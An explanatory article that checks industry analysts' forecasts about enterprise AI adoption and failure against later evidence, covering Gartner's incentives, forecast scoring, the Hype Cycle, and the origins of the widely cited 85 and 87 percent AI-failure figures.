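# The track record of industry analyst predictions about enterprise AI adoption and failure

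## What an analyst forecast is and how it can be graded

Industry analysts study the technology market and sell their research to companies that buy technology and companies that make it. The best-known analyst firms are Gartner, Forrester and IDC. Since the late 2010s, these firms, along with consultancies, universities and policy institutes, have regularly published figures on artificial intelligence in business, such as how many corporate AI projects will fail, what share of companies will use AI by some date, and how many trillions of dollars AI will add to the economy. Executives cite the figures in budget requests, vendors in sales presentations, and journalists in headlines. Many of the figures are forecasts, meaning statements about a future date, and a good number of those dates have now passed. Anyone can in principle check these forecasts, but doing so is difficult, partly because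 of how the figures reach the public and partly because of how they are worded.

### Who makes the figures and who pays for them

Gartner took in about $6.5 billion in 2025. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, $5.1 billion came from subscriptions to research and advice, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting, and it had 13,300 client enterprises. Subscribers normally sign for at least a year. Gartner's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its filing with the US securities regulator, describes its technology-market division as selling to both "users and providers of technology". Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* states that the vast majority of its revenue comes from users, while vendors buy market advice and exhibit space at conferences. Gartner bars its analysts from owning stock in the sectors they cover. It does no implementation work, so it earns nothing from installing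 one product over another.

These rules guard against favouring a particular vendor, but they do less about a firm's interest in the subject itself. Gartner told shareholders that AI "creates a long-term growth runway", and that its analysts now write about the topics that client searches and questions show to be most urgent. A firm that sells guidance to worried executives can benefit from a striking number about either mass adoption or mass failure. This incentive is not evidence against any particular figure, but it is a reason to ask why that figure reached the press instead of a less striking one.

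Consultancies have a more direct stake, because they sell the projects too. Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) reported revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025, more than 40 percent of it from AI and technology services. AI services alone brought in a quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). BCG's press releases include both an expanded partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a finding that two-thirds of top marketing leaders expect AI to disrupt how consumers behave. If such a firm reports that most companies get little from AI while a few leaders get a lot, a client may well conclude that it should hire someone who knows what the leaders know.

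University groups and policy institutes get most of their funding from grants, government contracts and sponsors, and they usually publish their full reports for free. Even so, their findings also tend to circulate as isolated figures. The claim that 95 percent of corporate pilots of generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) bring no return came from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and most people who repeat it have seen only the percentage.

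Most people can read only extracts from Gartner's forecasts. Under its press policy, analysts should give journalists enough for a story "while not giving away too much of what our clients pay for", and they may share only material that clients have already received. A press release is therefore an extract from a longer document, and outsiders who look for the original usually find an abstract. Brethenoux (2026), in *Signature Series*, asked a conference audience where AI had gone wrong. The public page for the talk has six short sentences, a contact form and a notice that Gartner's publications are opinions which "should not be construed as statements of fact". Under Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy*, anyone may quote a press release if they give its date, but client research requires licensed access, and quotations must be word for word because a paraphrase could alter the meaning.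 That concern is reasonable, given the history of these figures.

### From proof of concept to production

Companies usually take an AI system through three stages. A proof of concept is a small trial to see whether the idea can work. In a pilot, real users work with the system for a limited time before the company decides on full use. Production is regular use in real operations, where the system has to connect to other software, satisfy the security department and justify its cost. Companies use stages because costs rise at each one.

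Companies that run trials should expect to stop some of them. Suppose an insurer runs ten proofs of concept at $20,000 each, takes three of them into pilots at $100,000 each, and puts one into production, where it saves $2 million a year. Ninety percent of the proofs of concept and two-thirds of the pilots do not reach production. The insurer has also spent $500,000 on trials to find a system that saves four times that amount every year. A headline could accurately report any of these results.

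Analysts gave similar advice at the time. In a press release of 13 February 2018, Gartner (2018) told companies to expect early AI projects to produce, at best, lessons for later ones, and to set any financial target in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Gartner's advice in IBM's *Read Gartner’s seven reasons why AI isn’t like any other project* includes a "readiness to close down experimental AI projects" that show no clear benefit early on. In *100 Data and Analytics Predictions Through 2021*, a Gartner note for clients, Laney and Jain (2017) forecast that by 2020 a fifth of the AI proofs of concept then under way at the top 50 life science research organizations would reach production. They expressed no alarm at the implied failure rate of 80 percent.

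### A survey and a forecast in the same press release

A survey result records what people answered, while a forecast is a claim about a future date. The February 2018 release is a useful example because it contains both within a few paragraphs.

In the survey, 4 percent of chief information officers (CIOs, the executives who run corporate technology) had implemented AI and another 46 percent planned to. *Key Trends in Applying Real-World AI* (Elliot, 2019), a set of slides that a Gartner analyst presented at a technology conference in the US state of Georgia, gives more detail. Gartner had asked 3,138 respondents about their organizations' plans. Four percent had invested and deployed, 21 percent were in short-term planning, 25 percent were in medium- or long-term planning, 35 percent had AI on the radar with no action planned, and 14 percent had no interest.

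Those answers can yield several headlines. In November 2017, Gartner (2017) announced that 25 percent of organizations had deployed AI or had short-term plans to, which is the sum of the 4 and 21 percent. In February 2018, the headline was that nearly half of CIOs were planning to deploy it. On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *Gartner* (2018) reported that almost half of CIOs were planning AI pilots "soon", although more than half of the planners had chosen the medium- or long-term answer.

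The forecast part has two sentences that begin "Gartner predicts". The first is that by 2020, 20 percent of organizations would dedicate workers to monitoring and guiding neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, which learn from examples. The second is that through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes, a figure that was later cited for years as a failure rate. Neither prediction comes from a survey sample, whereas the 4 percent figure comes from 3,138 respondents. Laney and Jain explain that Gartner's analysts develop such predictions over the year from "hundreds of client and vendor interactions", other research, and discussion with colleagues. The predictions are the judgement of well-placed people and may be good, but nobody outside Gartner can repeat the process that produced them.

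Some figures look like analyst forecasts because they include a future date, but they report what survey respondents expect. In December 2018, Gartner (2018) reported that 27 percent of finance departments expected to deploy AI by 2020, based on a survey of more than 400 organizations. If only 10 percent had gone on to deploy it, the departments' expectations would have been wrong, but Gartner's report would still have been accurate.

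### Four questions to ask of a forecast

A forecast can be marked right or wrong only if it is clear exactly what has to happen for it to come true, which group the percentage is taken from, and what the deadline is. Someone must also have since measured the same thing, not just something with a similar name.

The denominator of a statistic can easily change within a single document. In October 2018, Gartner (2018) announced in a headline that 70 percent of AI projects in digital commerce were successful, but in the text it reported that 70 percent of *organizations* described their AI projects as very or extremely successful. All 307 organizations in the survey were also using or piloting AI at the time, so the survey excluded companies that had tried it and given up.

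The definition of adoption can also change. In January 2019 Gartner (2019) announced that 37 percent of organizations had implemented AI "in some form", up 270 percent in four years and triple the figure of a year before. The four-year comparison, however, started from 10 percent, a figure that counted firms that had deployed AI "or would do so shortly". Elliot's slides for the 2019 survey give 14 percent deployed and 23 percent in short-term planning, which add up to 37. On that wide definition, the figure had grown by about half, from 25 percent a year earlier. Only the narrow count, from 4 percent to 14, gives a tripling. Gartner's two growth rates therefore seem to use different definitions of "implemented", and someone checking an adoption forecast against the 37 percent could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

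The neural-network forecast does badly on this test, first because the event it predicts is poorly defined. "Dedicate workers" might mean employing someone full-time with that title, or having an engineer check the fraud model on Friday afternoons. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a firm whose software supplier does the monitoring. Neither the press release nor the 2017 client note settles these questions.

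It is even less clear which organizations the 20 percent refers to. Laney and Jain wrote "companies" in June 2017, but the release eight months later used "organizations", which includes public agencies and charities. If the group is every organization in the world, the forecast was almost certain to fail, because most organizations are very small. If it is the large organizations that answer Gartner's CIO survey, the forecast was at least doubtful, since only 14 percent of them had deployed any kind of AI in the 2019 survey. If it is organizations already running neural networks, 20 percent looks very easy to reach, because someone generally has to look after such a system.

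The forecast has a deadline, but "by 2020" could mean before the year began or before it ended. Laney and Jain write "YE20" for year-end 2020 elsewhere in the same list, which suggests the earlier reading but doesn't prove it. A year's difference matters when the share of deployers is rising by ten points annually. The closest later data in Gartner's own series is the 2019 CIO survey, which asked about plans for artificial intelligence but not about who tends the networks. So the forecast can't be graded as a hit or a miss, because any score would depend on how the scorer reads it.

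Some Gartner forecasts are easier to grade. The 2017 list includes a prediction that autonomous trucks would carry less than 1 percent of long-haul road freight by 2021, which anyone with freight statistics could check. The same list predicts that algorithms would "positively alter the behavior" of more than a billion workers by 2020, which seems hard to check. The firm's spending forecasts are more precise than either. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide IT spending of $6.15 trillion for the year, a rise of 10.8 percent, based on an analysis of sales by more than a thousand vendors. Eleven weeks later, Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to $6.31 trillion, a rise of 13.5 percent. The revision is easy to see because the first figure was exact. A grader would still have to decide which version to mark, and would depend on Gartner's own market database, which only clients can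 see in full, for the closest measure of actual spending.

### "At least" and the problem of confidence

A forecast can pass all four questions and still have little chance of being wrong. "At least 30 percent of firms will do this by 2027" is true for any outcome from 30 to 100 percent, while "between 30 and 40 percent" is true only within a ten-point band. If the real figure turns out to be 90 percent, the first forecast counts as correct even though its number was 60 points too low, and the second is wrong. Minimums are common in the 2017 list, which includes more than 40 percent of data science tasks automated and more than 70 percent of enterprises continuously monitoring for sensitive data incidents. The lower the minimum, the safer the forecast and the less a reader learns from it. An exact figure such as "20 percent" will almost always be wrong if taken literally, so the reader has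 to choose a margin of error that the forecaster never gave.

Weather forecasters faced the same problem. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that scoring rules led forecasters into "hedging" and "playing the system", choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. He proposed that forecasters state a probability and be scored on its distance from what happened. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better.

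Here are two invented analysts and four invented events, each of them a finding in some future survey.

| Event | Happened? | Analyst A's probability | A's squared error | Analyst B's probability | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most banks use an AI coding tool | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Most insurers have a customer chatbot | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Most hospitals use AI to draft notes | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
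| Most law firms have stopped an AI pilot | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.125** | | **0.25** |

Both analysts leaned the right way three times out of four, so a simple count of hits cannot separate them. The Brier score can, because B was certain about the hospitals and wrong. B's 0.25 is what a person would get by answering 0.5 to everything. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these.)

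A score needs a baseline for comparison. Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew only that it rained three times in ten, and said 30 percent every time, would have scored 0.42. Stated probabilities also reveal overconfidence. In a set of 85 forecasts, Brier found that it rained only half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80 percent or more.

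These scoring methods do not work on "20 percent of organizations will dedicate workers to neural networks". Gartner's 20 percent is the predicted size of a group, and it does not show how sure the analysts were. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of weather scientists, uses different methods to check forecasts of amounts, such as millimetres of rain, and forecasts of probabilities. Putting 0.2 into Brier's formula would treat Gartner's figure as a one-in-five chance of something, which nobody at Gartner claimed. With good later data one could measure how far off the amount was, say 8 points if the true share came out at 12 percent, but one could not tell whether the analysts had thought such a miss likely or almost impossible. Laney and Jain attach no probability to any of the forecasts on their list. A version that could be scored would have given,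 for example, a 70 percent chance that between 15 and 25 percent of respondents to the CIO survey published in late 2020 would report at least one employee whose main job is to monitor neural networks.

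## Reviews of the analysts' past forecasts

Judging whether a firm is usually right requires checking many of its old forecasts. Gartner's analysts write lists of dated forecasts, called strategic planning assumptions, in a series of client notes titled "Predicts". Most of the people who have reviewed such lists work for the firms that wrote them.

### How the firms grade themselves

*Predicts 2025* (Krensky, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gartner note on AI in data analysis, includes a short section called "A Look Back" because clients had asked for one. The analysts say they "intentionally selected" one past prediction that was on target and one that missed, but only the miss appears. That prediction, made in 2024, was that by 2025 AI would turn 90 percent of the people who read analytics content, such as sales dashboards, into people who create it. The analysts concede that the real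 share is "nowhere near 90%" and that these users took up the tools much more slowly than expected.

In a note published on 26 February 2025, Gartner openly admitted that its forecast was too high, but it gave no measured figure, so readers cannot tell by how much. The date suggests that the analysts either took "by 2025" to mean before the year began or thought the gap was too wide to close in the remaining ten months.

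Even if the section had included the promised hit, readers could not have calculated a hit rate from it, because the analysts decided in advance how many hits and misses to include. A firm that gets 90% of its forecasts right could publish one hit and one miss every year, and so could a firm that gets 90% wrong.

Forrester publishes a longer review. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025), published that autumn, presented "some of" the year's hits and misses. It listed four hits and two misses but did not give the total number of predictions. If there were 60, for example, the overall hit rate could be anywhere from 7 to 97 percent.

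Some of the individual grades are sound. Forrester predicted that Starlink, the satellite internet service, would double its subscribers to 6 million, and company officials reported more than that by early June. It also predicted that fewer than 20 percent of enterprises would bet on product-led growth, a strategy in which the product itself is meant to win customers. When Forrester asked marketers the same question in 2024 and 2025, the share naming that strategy as a top priority fell from 25 to 13 percent.

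Forrester made one of its missed predictions in ambiguous terms, writing that "thirty percent more" chief information officers at large firms would take charge of their company's chief data officer. In 2024, 39 percent of chief data officers reported to the chief information officer. Thirty percent more than that is about 51 percent, but Forrester explains that it expected the total almost to double, which means an increase of 30 percentage points. The share fell, so the prediction was wrong on both readings, but a result of 55 percent would have met the first and fallen short of the second.

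Of the grades Forrester gave its own past predictions, the one that matters most for corporate AI has the weakest support. Forrester had predicted that three out of four companies that build ambitious agentic systems on their own would fail, and it scored this as a hit. (Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.) Its evidence was that most agentic systems reaching production run on vendors' platforms, and that MIT researchers had found 95 percent of organizations getting no return from generative AI. Forrester added its own estimate that agentic investments are "in the same ballpark". But the MIT figure covers everyone who invested in generative AI, including companies that bought a finished product, and a project can work as designed without earning anything. No one counted the companies that tried to build agents alone, so this evidence can't show whether three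 out of four of them failed.

Reviewing every prediction each year would remove the selection problem. Real Story Group's *How did RSG's 2016 predictions pan out?* (2017) is one of the annual reviews that this small analyst firm began with its 2011 predictions. The first 2016 prediction was that software for managing creative work would "break through", and the review's verdict is "Yes, definitely", because vendors were increasingly adding such tools. The grading is informal, with no threshold for "break through", so it is hard to see what would have counted as a failed prediction.

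### Gartner's 71 percent

In 1997, Gartner reviewed 400 strategic planning assumptions it had made in 1992 and judged 71 percent of them accurate, according to Computerworld's late-1990s cover story *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* Accuracy was highest for platforms and operating systems, at 73 percent, and lowest for business applications and their development, at 68 percent. If each area had about a hundred forecasts, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Gartner took the results as a sign that it was striking the right balance between obvious statements and difficult calls.

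Gartner scored its own 400 forecasts as 71 percent accurate, but that figure means little without a baseline. Computerworld's journalists found that analysts avoided saying that token ring, a networking standard of the time, was finished, and said instead that its market share would continue to drop. Anyone who followed the market could have predicted that, and 400 forecasts of that kind should score well above 71 percent. If the forecasts were bold, 71 percent is impressive. Only Gartner knows the mix of easy and bold forecasts.

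The journalists ran their own check by digging out briefing notes from the early and mid-1990s and comparing them with events.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| IDC, 1996: shipments of NetWare, a server operating system, will grow 25 percent in 1997 | They fell 9.4 percent |
| IDC, 1996: the world chip market will reach $300 billion in two years | It came to about $125 billion in 1998 |
| IDC, 1996: IT spending in Asia-Pacific will grow 16 percent in 1997–98 | It fell 26 percent |
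| Gartner, 1991: most leading software-design tools will support object-oriented methods by 1994 | Most did not until 1998 |
| Gartner, 1992: ATM, a fast networking standard, will be the norm on desktops in large enterprises by 1997 | High cost kept it largely to network backbones |
| Gartner, 1996: cheap "network computers" will appeal to only a small fraction of office workers | About 450,000 shipped in 1998, well below expectations |

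Journalists pick memorable cases, so the table, like Forrester's list, doesn't show how often analysts were right. It is more useful for showing that analysts did well on established technology such as mainframes and storage, and usually got the direction right elsewhere. They did worse on the size and timing of changes in new markets, which had little history to extrapolate from. The Asian financial crisis threw IDC's regional forecasts far off, though it also surprised the World Bank. Corporate AI has much less in common with mainframes than with the web in 1993, which the analyst firm Meta Group left out of its conference summary on global networking.

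### Corrections and disclaimers

Gartner also publishes a list of its corrections. *Corrections 2025* (2025) has more than 70 entries for 19 September to 26 December alone, many of them minor. Gartner corrected the location of one software vendor's headquarters, raised several product ratings by 0.1 because of rounding errors, and changed the share of salespeople who felt overwhelmed from 70 to 78 percent. It also recalculated some rows in a forecast of data-centre storage and withdrew two "Predicts 2026" notes because they had gone out too early.

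None of those entries concerns a forecast that failed to come true. In an older list, *Corrections 2014* (2014), Gartner likewise reissued a forecast of mobile phone sales because of an error in the Middle East and African data. Gartner corrects a forecast if its arithmetic was wrong when published, but not if it later fails to come true. The policy is defensible, since a failed prediction is not a publishing error. But a reader who searches the corrections for the 90 percent forecast about analytics users will probably not find it, even though Gartner's own analysts have marked it as missed.

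Krensky and colleagues' note ends with Gartner's standard notice that its publications are opinion and that the firm "disclaims all warranties as to the accuracy, completeness or adequacy" of the information. The notice covers the entire document, so readers cannot use it to tell measurements, such as the survey of 703 managers, from forecasts, such as the one about 2028.

### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's best-known forecasting tool is the Hype Cycle, a curve of expectations over time that it first published in 1995. The curve begins when a new technology appears (the "technology trigger") and climbs with excitement to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then drops into the "trough of disillusionment" and rises gently along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where companies use the technology routinely. Each year Gartner places technologies at points along the curve.

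Gartner's analysts place technologies on the Hype Cycle partly by judgement. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists the inputs as stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries. Gartner's method paper (2003) also has a section on estimating how long a technology will take to mature. Gartner tells clients that the method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time", so every placement implies a forecast, such as that a technology in the trough today should later climb out of it.

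Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace the hype cycle curve to two older theories. One describes how expectations shoot up and collapse. The other is the S-curve, on which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Combining them is a problem because the left side of the chart follows how excited people are, while the right side seems to follow how well the technology works, and a single vertical axis cannot measure both.

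Steinert and Leifer collected Gartner's hype cycle charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009 and followed the 46 technologies on them. They then tested three (tidal power, photovoltaic generation, and power from gasified coal) against counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model so that analysts could calculate a technology's position. Three technologies from one sector are a small sample for judging the whole method, but news counts are a fair test because Gartner itself uses media mentions as an input.

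Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery in Gartner's technology databases and found "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They suggest that researchers look for hype within existing models of how technologies age, without necessarily keeping the Hype Cycle. Steinert worked on both papers, so their findings are not fully independent.

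The broadest test is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), which the venture capitalist Michael Mullany wrote after finding no useful retrospective of the charts. He reviewed all seventeen Hype Cycles for Emerging Technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", a line quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. Mullany argues that people believe in the curve because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest, and because they remember old predictions as better than they were. His review relies on his own judgement of where each technology went and uses no formal statistics, but it is much broader than the academic papers.

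Gartner's changes to its charts make its past forecasts easier to forget. Gerard, a system administrator who writes about cryptocurrency, points out that some technologies vanish from one year to the next, and that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. In its June 2024 chart for AI, Gartner (2024) listed three items it had removed. It had folded one into a broader category, moved another to a different chart, and dropped "AI maker and teaching kits" because of "a lack of hype". A technology that people stop talking about may be the clearest failure, but it leaves the chart with no recorded outcome.

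Gartner has since allowed for failure in its hype cycle charts, and by 2018 its guide to them included the label "obsolete before plateau" for an innovation that fails in the market or loses to a rival before it matures. The label is more honest, but it also makes the curve harder to refute, because the chart can now account for technologies that die as well as those that recover. Mark Raskino, who co-wrote Gartner's book on the method, told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, so a technology stuck in the trough for a decade fits as well.

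### Cloud AI services in the trough

In the summer of 2024, Gartner placed cloud AI services, AI tools that companies rent over the internet, in the trough of disillusionment. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) quotes Gartner as attributing this to problems that vendors and users had run into with the services, starting with their capacity. Capacity shortages are an odd sign of disillusionment, since they usually happen when demand exceeds supply.

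The report on generative AI was equally mixed. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quotes Gartner's June 2024 view that generative AI had passed the peak of inflated expectations, although investment in AI had "reached a new high". Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* attributes the speed at which AI moves through the chart partly to the amount of investment. Apparently, either enthusiasm had fallen while investment rose, or the peak was still ahead, and the chart cannot show which. Campus Technology reported that AI had "hit rock bottom" on the Hype Cycle, though the trough placement was for one market. Days later, Gartner forecast that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects.

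In February 2025, Krensky and colleagues wrote that organizations were passing through the trough "right now" and, in the next sentence, that "inflated expectations can go higher still". They also called the AI Hype Cycle "highly unpredictable and volatile". A manager deciding whether to sign a three-year contract for AI services could find support for either choice in these statements. The chart is still a sensible reminder that early enthusiasm usually runs ahead of results and that disappointment is no reason to give up on everything. As a forecast about AI, however, it is hard to check. Gartner estimates how long a technology will take to mature, but without a numerical measure of expectations, an outsider cannot tell whether AI has left the trough.

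### How analysts make predictions and answer for them

For *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016), Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh interviewed and observed analysts who produce these forecasts at Gartner and other firms. According to an LSE review of the book, they had excellent access to Gartner. Pollock and Williams defend the firm against critics who, in their view, dismissed its work without finding out how analysts do it.

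Much of analysts' forecasting work happens in conversation. Krensky and colleagues list as evidence three surveys, one of 152 IT leaders, and a year of client inquiries about analytics and AI. Gartner warns that each survey reflects only its respondents and not "the market as a whole", but the same note puts no such limit on its forecasts, one of which concerns half of all business decisions. Pollock and Williams found that conferences also help analysts validate their predictions, since the audience works with the technology every day. An audience can judge whether a prediction sounds right and would help in a budget meeting, but not whether it will come true.

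*The Business of Expectations*, by Pollock and Williams, compares the kinds of statement analysts make about the future and how others hold them to account for each. Gartner's corrections list fits this approach well. A vendor with a wrong rating has every reason to complain the same week, and Gartner will fix an error of 0.1. When a forecast about "organizations" fails four years later, no particular company has suffered, and the analyst may have changed jobs.

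Pollock and Williams also draw on performativity, the idea that describing a market can help create it. This makes forecasts harder to grade. If Gartner tells thousands of clients that most of their competitors will soon use AI agents, some will buy agents to keep up, and the forecast will look better than Gartner's knowledge justified. A warning about failure can become less accurate, because companies that take it seriously may fix their data or cancel weak projects early, and fewer of the remaining projects will fail. A record of accurate forecasts would still be useful, but it would not prove foresight.

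### What an independent audit would need

Buyers and rivals have been asking for years for a record of how accurate analysts' predictions are. DevX, a site for software developers, observed that analyst firms rarely compare their past predictions with actual data. Nucleus Research, a competing analyst firm, wrote in its *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* that it had "yet to see a track record" from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. It cited Gartner's 2009 forecast that Symbian would be the leading smartphone operating system in 2012, when Symbian instead sank toward the bottom. A technology buyer named Morley told Tech Monitor that analyst predictions lean toward companies with big budgets, and that an independent review of all the big firms' predictions would be worth subscribing to.

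When outsiders score the analysts' past forecasts, the result depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. *2017 AI/ML Mainstream*, from an unofficial website by ttu, gives Gartner's AI trend for 2017 three points out of five. Gartner had named deep learning, neural networks and language processing as the technologies to watch. The site deducts points because the real breakthrough came from large language models, which it treats as a different paradigm. But large language models are deep neural networks that process language, so another scorer could reasonably award full marks.

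A proper audit would start from a complete list of a firm's forecasts in their original wording, including those in client notes, so that nobody could leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditors could then grade a random sample. If a firm had made 400 forecasts and about 70 percent were right, a sample of 100 would usually give a hit rate within about nine points of the true one. Before looking at any outcomes, the auditors would have to write down what counts as a hit for each forecast, which data will decide it and how close is close enough. They should report the number of forecasts too vague to grade as a separate category, because dropping them would make the firm's record look better than it is. At least two people should grade each forecast independently. The auditors would also need to compare the results with a simple baseline, such as assuming that last year's trend continues,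 to show whether the analysts added anything.

No one seems to have published an audit of past forecasts by Gartner, Forrester or IDC. The main obstacle is that only subscribers can see the full lists. The firms have their own lists, and Gartner did a version of such an audit in 1997, when its own staff judged 400 forecasts.

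## Tracing the 85, 87 and 80 percent failure figures to their sources

The best-known figures on AI failure have been reworded so much that few people who repeat them know the original claims, so those claims need to be found before anyone audits whether the analysts' forecasts came true. In the usual versions, 85 percent of AI projects fail, 87 percent of data science projects never reach production, and RAND, an American policy research institute, has measured a failure rate of 80 percent. The 85 percent figure goes back to forecasts about "big data", the name companies used in the 2010s for storing and analysing very large collections of records.

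### From 60 to 85 percent

In September 2015, Gartner (2015) predicted that through 2017, 60 percent of big data projects would "fail to go beyond piloting and experimentation" and be abandoned. The press release was mostly advice for managers. Gartner did not explain how it arrived at the figure or which companies' projects it covered.

In October 2017, more than two months before the forecast period ended, *Top 5 Reasons Why Your Data Analytics Project Isn’t Meeting Your Expectations* (Lamorena, 2017), written for the accounting firm BDO, restated the forecast in the present tense: 60 percent of big data projects "fail to go beyond piloting and experimentation, according to Gartner". INFORMS (2019), a professional association for analytics specialists, kept both the date and the future sense, writing that Gartner had estimated in 2015 that 60 percent of projects would fail over the next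 two years.

By then, other numbers were also being attributed to Gartner. Datanami's *Will Overconfidence Kill Big Data?* (2017) credited the firm with a prediction that 80 percent of big data projects would fail by 2018. In November 2017, Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker tweeted that the 60 percent figure had been "too conservative" and the real rate was "closer to 85 percent". Asay (2017), in *85% of big data projects fail*, reported the remark the same week and described 85 percent as the rate "that Gartner has uncovered". Heudecker told Asay that projects went wrong because of internal politics, missing skills and the difficulty of connecting new systems to old ones, but Asay mentions no survey or sample behind the number. Axryd (2019), in *Why 85% of Big Data projects fail*, noted that the tweet was no longer online but still used the figure in the headline.

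The 85 percent figure may come from an earlier Gartner survey. In June 2016 the firm asked 199 members of its research panel about big data, and Gartner (2016) reported that only 15 percent of businesses had put their project into production, up from 14 percent the year before. Heudecker was the main analyst commenting on those results. Neither Asay nor Axryd connects the two numbers, so the link is a guess. If the guess is right, the 85 percent was never a failure rate, because a company still running a pilot hasn't failed. Only 48 percent of respondents had invested in big data. If the 15 percent refers to everyone in the survey, more than half of the other 85 percent had no project that could fail, and nearly a third of the investors were already in production.

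A survey from the same year found almost the opposite. SiliconANGLE's *Survey finds high satisfaction with enterprise big data initiatives* (2017) reported that 80 percent of respondents at 50 very large American firms, most of them in finance, called their big data investments successful, and fewer than 2 percent called them failures. Asay knew of this survey and argued that executives praise projects while the teams who run them know better. That may well be true, but Heudecker had published no survey of those teams. Neither executives' ratings of their own projects nor an analyst's tweet is a good basis for a failure rate.

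### "Erroneous outcomes"

In February 2018, three months after Heudecker's tweet, Gartner predicted that 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the people running the projects. The forecast appeared in a passage about skills, next to a finding that 53 percent of organizations rated their ability to mine and exploit data as "limited", the lowest level.

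A project can deliver erroneous outcomes without failing. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on the records of customers who rarely travel, and the detector then blocks the cards of several hundred people on holiday every month. These are erroneous outcomes caused by biased data, but if the detector also saves the bank millions of dollars a year, the bank would keep it and try to fix the errors. A system also has to be running before it can deliver any outcome, so the 2018 forecast concerns the quality of AI that companies use, while the 2015 forecast concerned projects that were never put into use.

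On a loose reading, the 2018 forecast was almost certain to come true, since nearly every system that learns from data makes some mistakes, and some of them come from its data. A stricter reading would need a threshold for the number or seriousness of errors, and Gartner set none. The firm had now used the 85 percent figure for two kinds of technology project within a hundred days, and anyone who half remembered both could easily come up with "85 percent of AI projects fail".

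Kidd's *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, a post on the blog of the software company BMC, shows how Gartner's prediction changed when it was repeated. Kidd wrote that 85 percent of AI projects "won't deliver for CIOs", which the post worked out as three successes and 17 disappointments in every 20 projects. The headline puts "not deliver" in quotation marks, though Gartner's release does not contain those words. Kidd's references are two news stories, one from ZDNet and one from InformationWeek, with no link to Gartner. Kidd attributed the shortfall to the risk of replacing old systems, unsuitable data and a shortage of talent, and did not mention bias, the reason Gartner gave.

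Restating the 85 percent prediction as 17 out of 20 makes it sound like a count, as though someone had looked at twenty projects and found three that worked, although restating percentages this way is normally good practice.

At the start of the 2020s, Microsoft wrote that Gartner, in a report on AI called *Predicts 2019*, had "found that 85% of use cases leveraging AI techniques will fail". Despite the word "found", the figure is a forecast, because it concerns future failures and Gartner's "Predicts" notes contain forecasts.

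Several writers have tried to correct the record. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a chapter in a technical book, traces "fail to deliver" to the 2018 release and says people had taken "some poetic license" with it. *Why do AI Projects Fail?*, a post on a project management site, made the same correction in November 2025, almost three years after the forecast period ended. But the post also altered Gartner's words, listing the causes as "bias in the data, misaligned algorithms, or project team implementation", although Gartner had not written "misaligned" or "implementation". *Confronting the tension between executive pressure for AI integration timelines*, an online essay with a long review of AI statistics, warns that people misquote the forecast, then quotes nearly the same altered wording as Gartner's own.

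### VentureBeat's 87 percent

The 87 percent figure became famous through a VentureBeat (2019) article about a panel at the publication's own conference in July 2019. The speakers were Deborah Leff, chief technology officer for data science and AI at IBM, and Chris Chapo, head of data and analytics at the clothing retailer Gap. The reporter asks why "only 13% of data science projects, or just one out of every 10", reach production. Thirteen percent is closer to one in eight. The article names no source for the number and quotes neither speaker giving it, but it paraphrases Chapo's advice as three ways to avoid "becoming one of the 87%".

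Chapo also told the audience about an algorithm that estimated which clothing sizes Gap needed to meet demand. An engineer had rewritten it in Java and installed it four years earlier. Two weeks before the conference, Gap discovered that it had been broken for three and a half of those years. A count of projects that reached production would include this one as a success. Such a count can just as easily be wrong about projects that never reached production. In Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, a practitioner who works for a drug company points out that more than 80 percent of vaccines fail, and argues that a project isn't necessarily a failure because its model stays out of production.

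According to *Confronting the tension*, in 2023 Mateusz Kwaśniak traced the 87 percent figure to a 2017 guest article on the news site CIO Dive by James Roberts, chief data scientist at the firm Quisitive. Roberts wrote that "a mere 13%" of data and analytics projects reach completion, and that only 8 percent of company leaders are completely satisfied with the ones that do. He named no source either. The essay adds that Leff paraphrased Roberts on stage, but VentureBeat's article does not confirm this.

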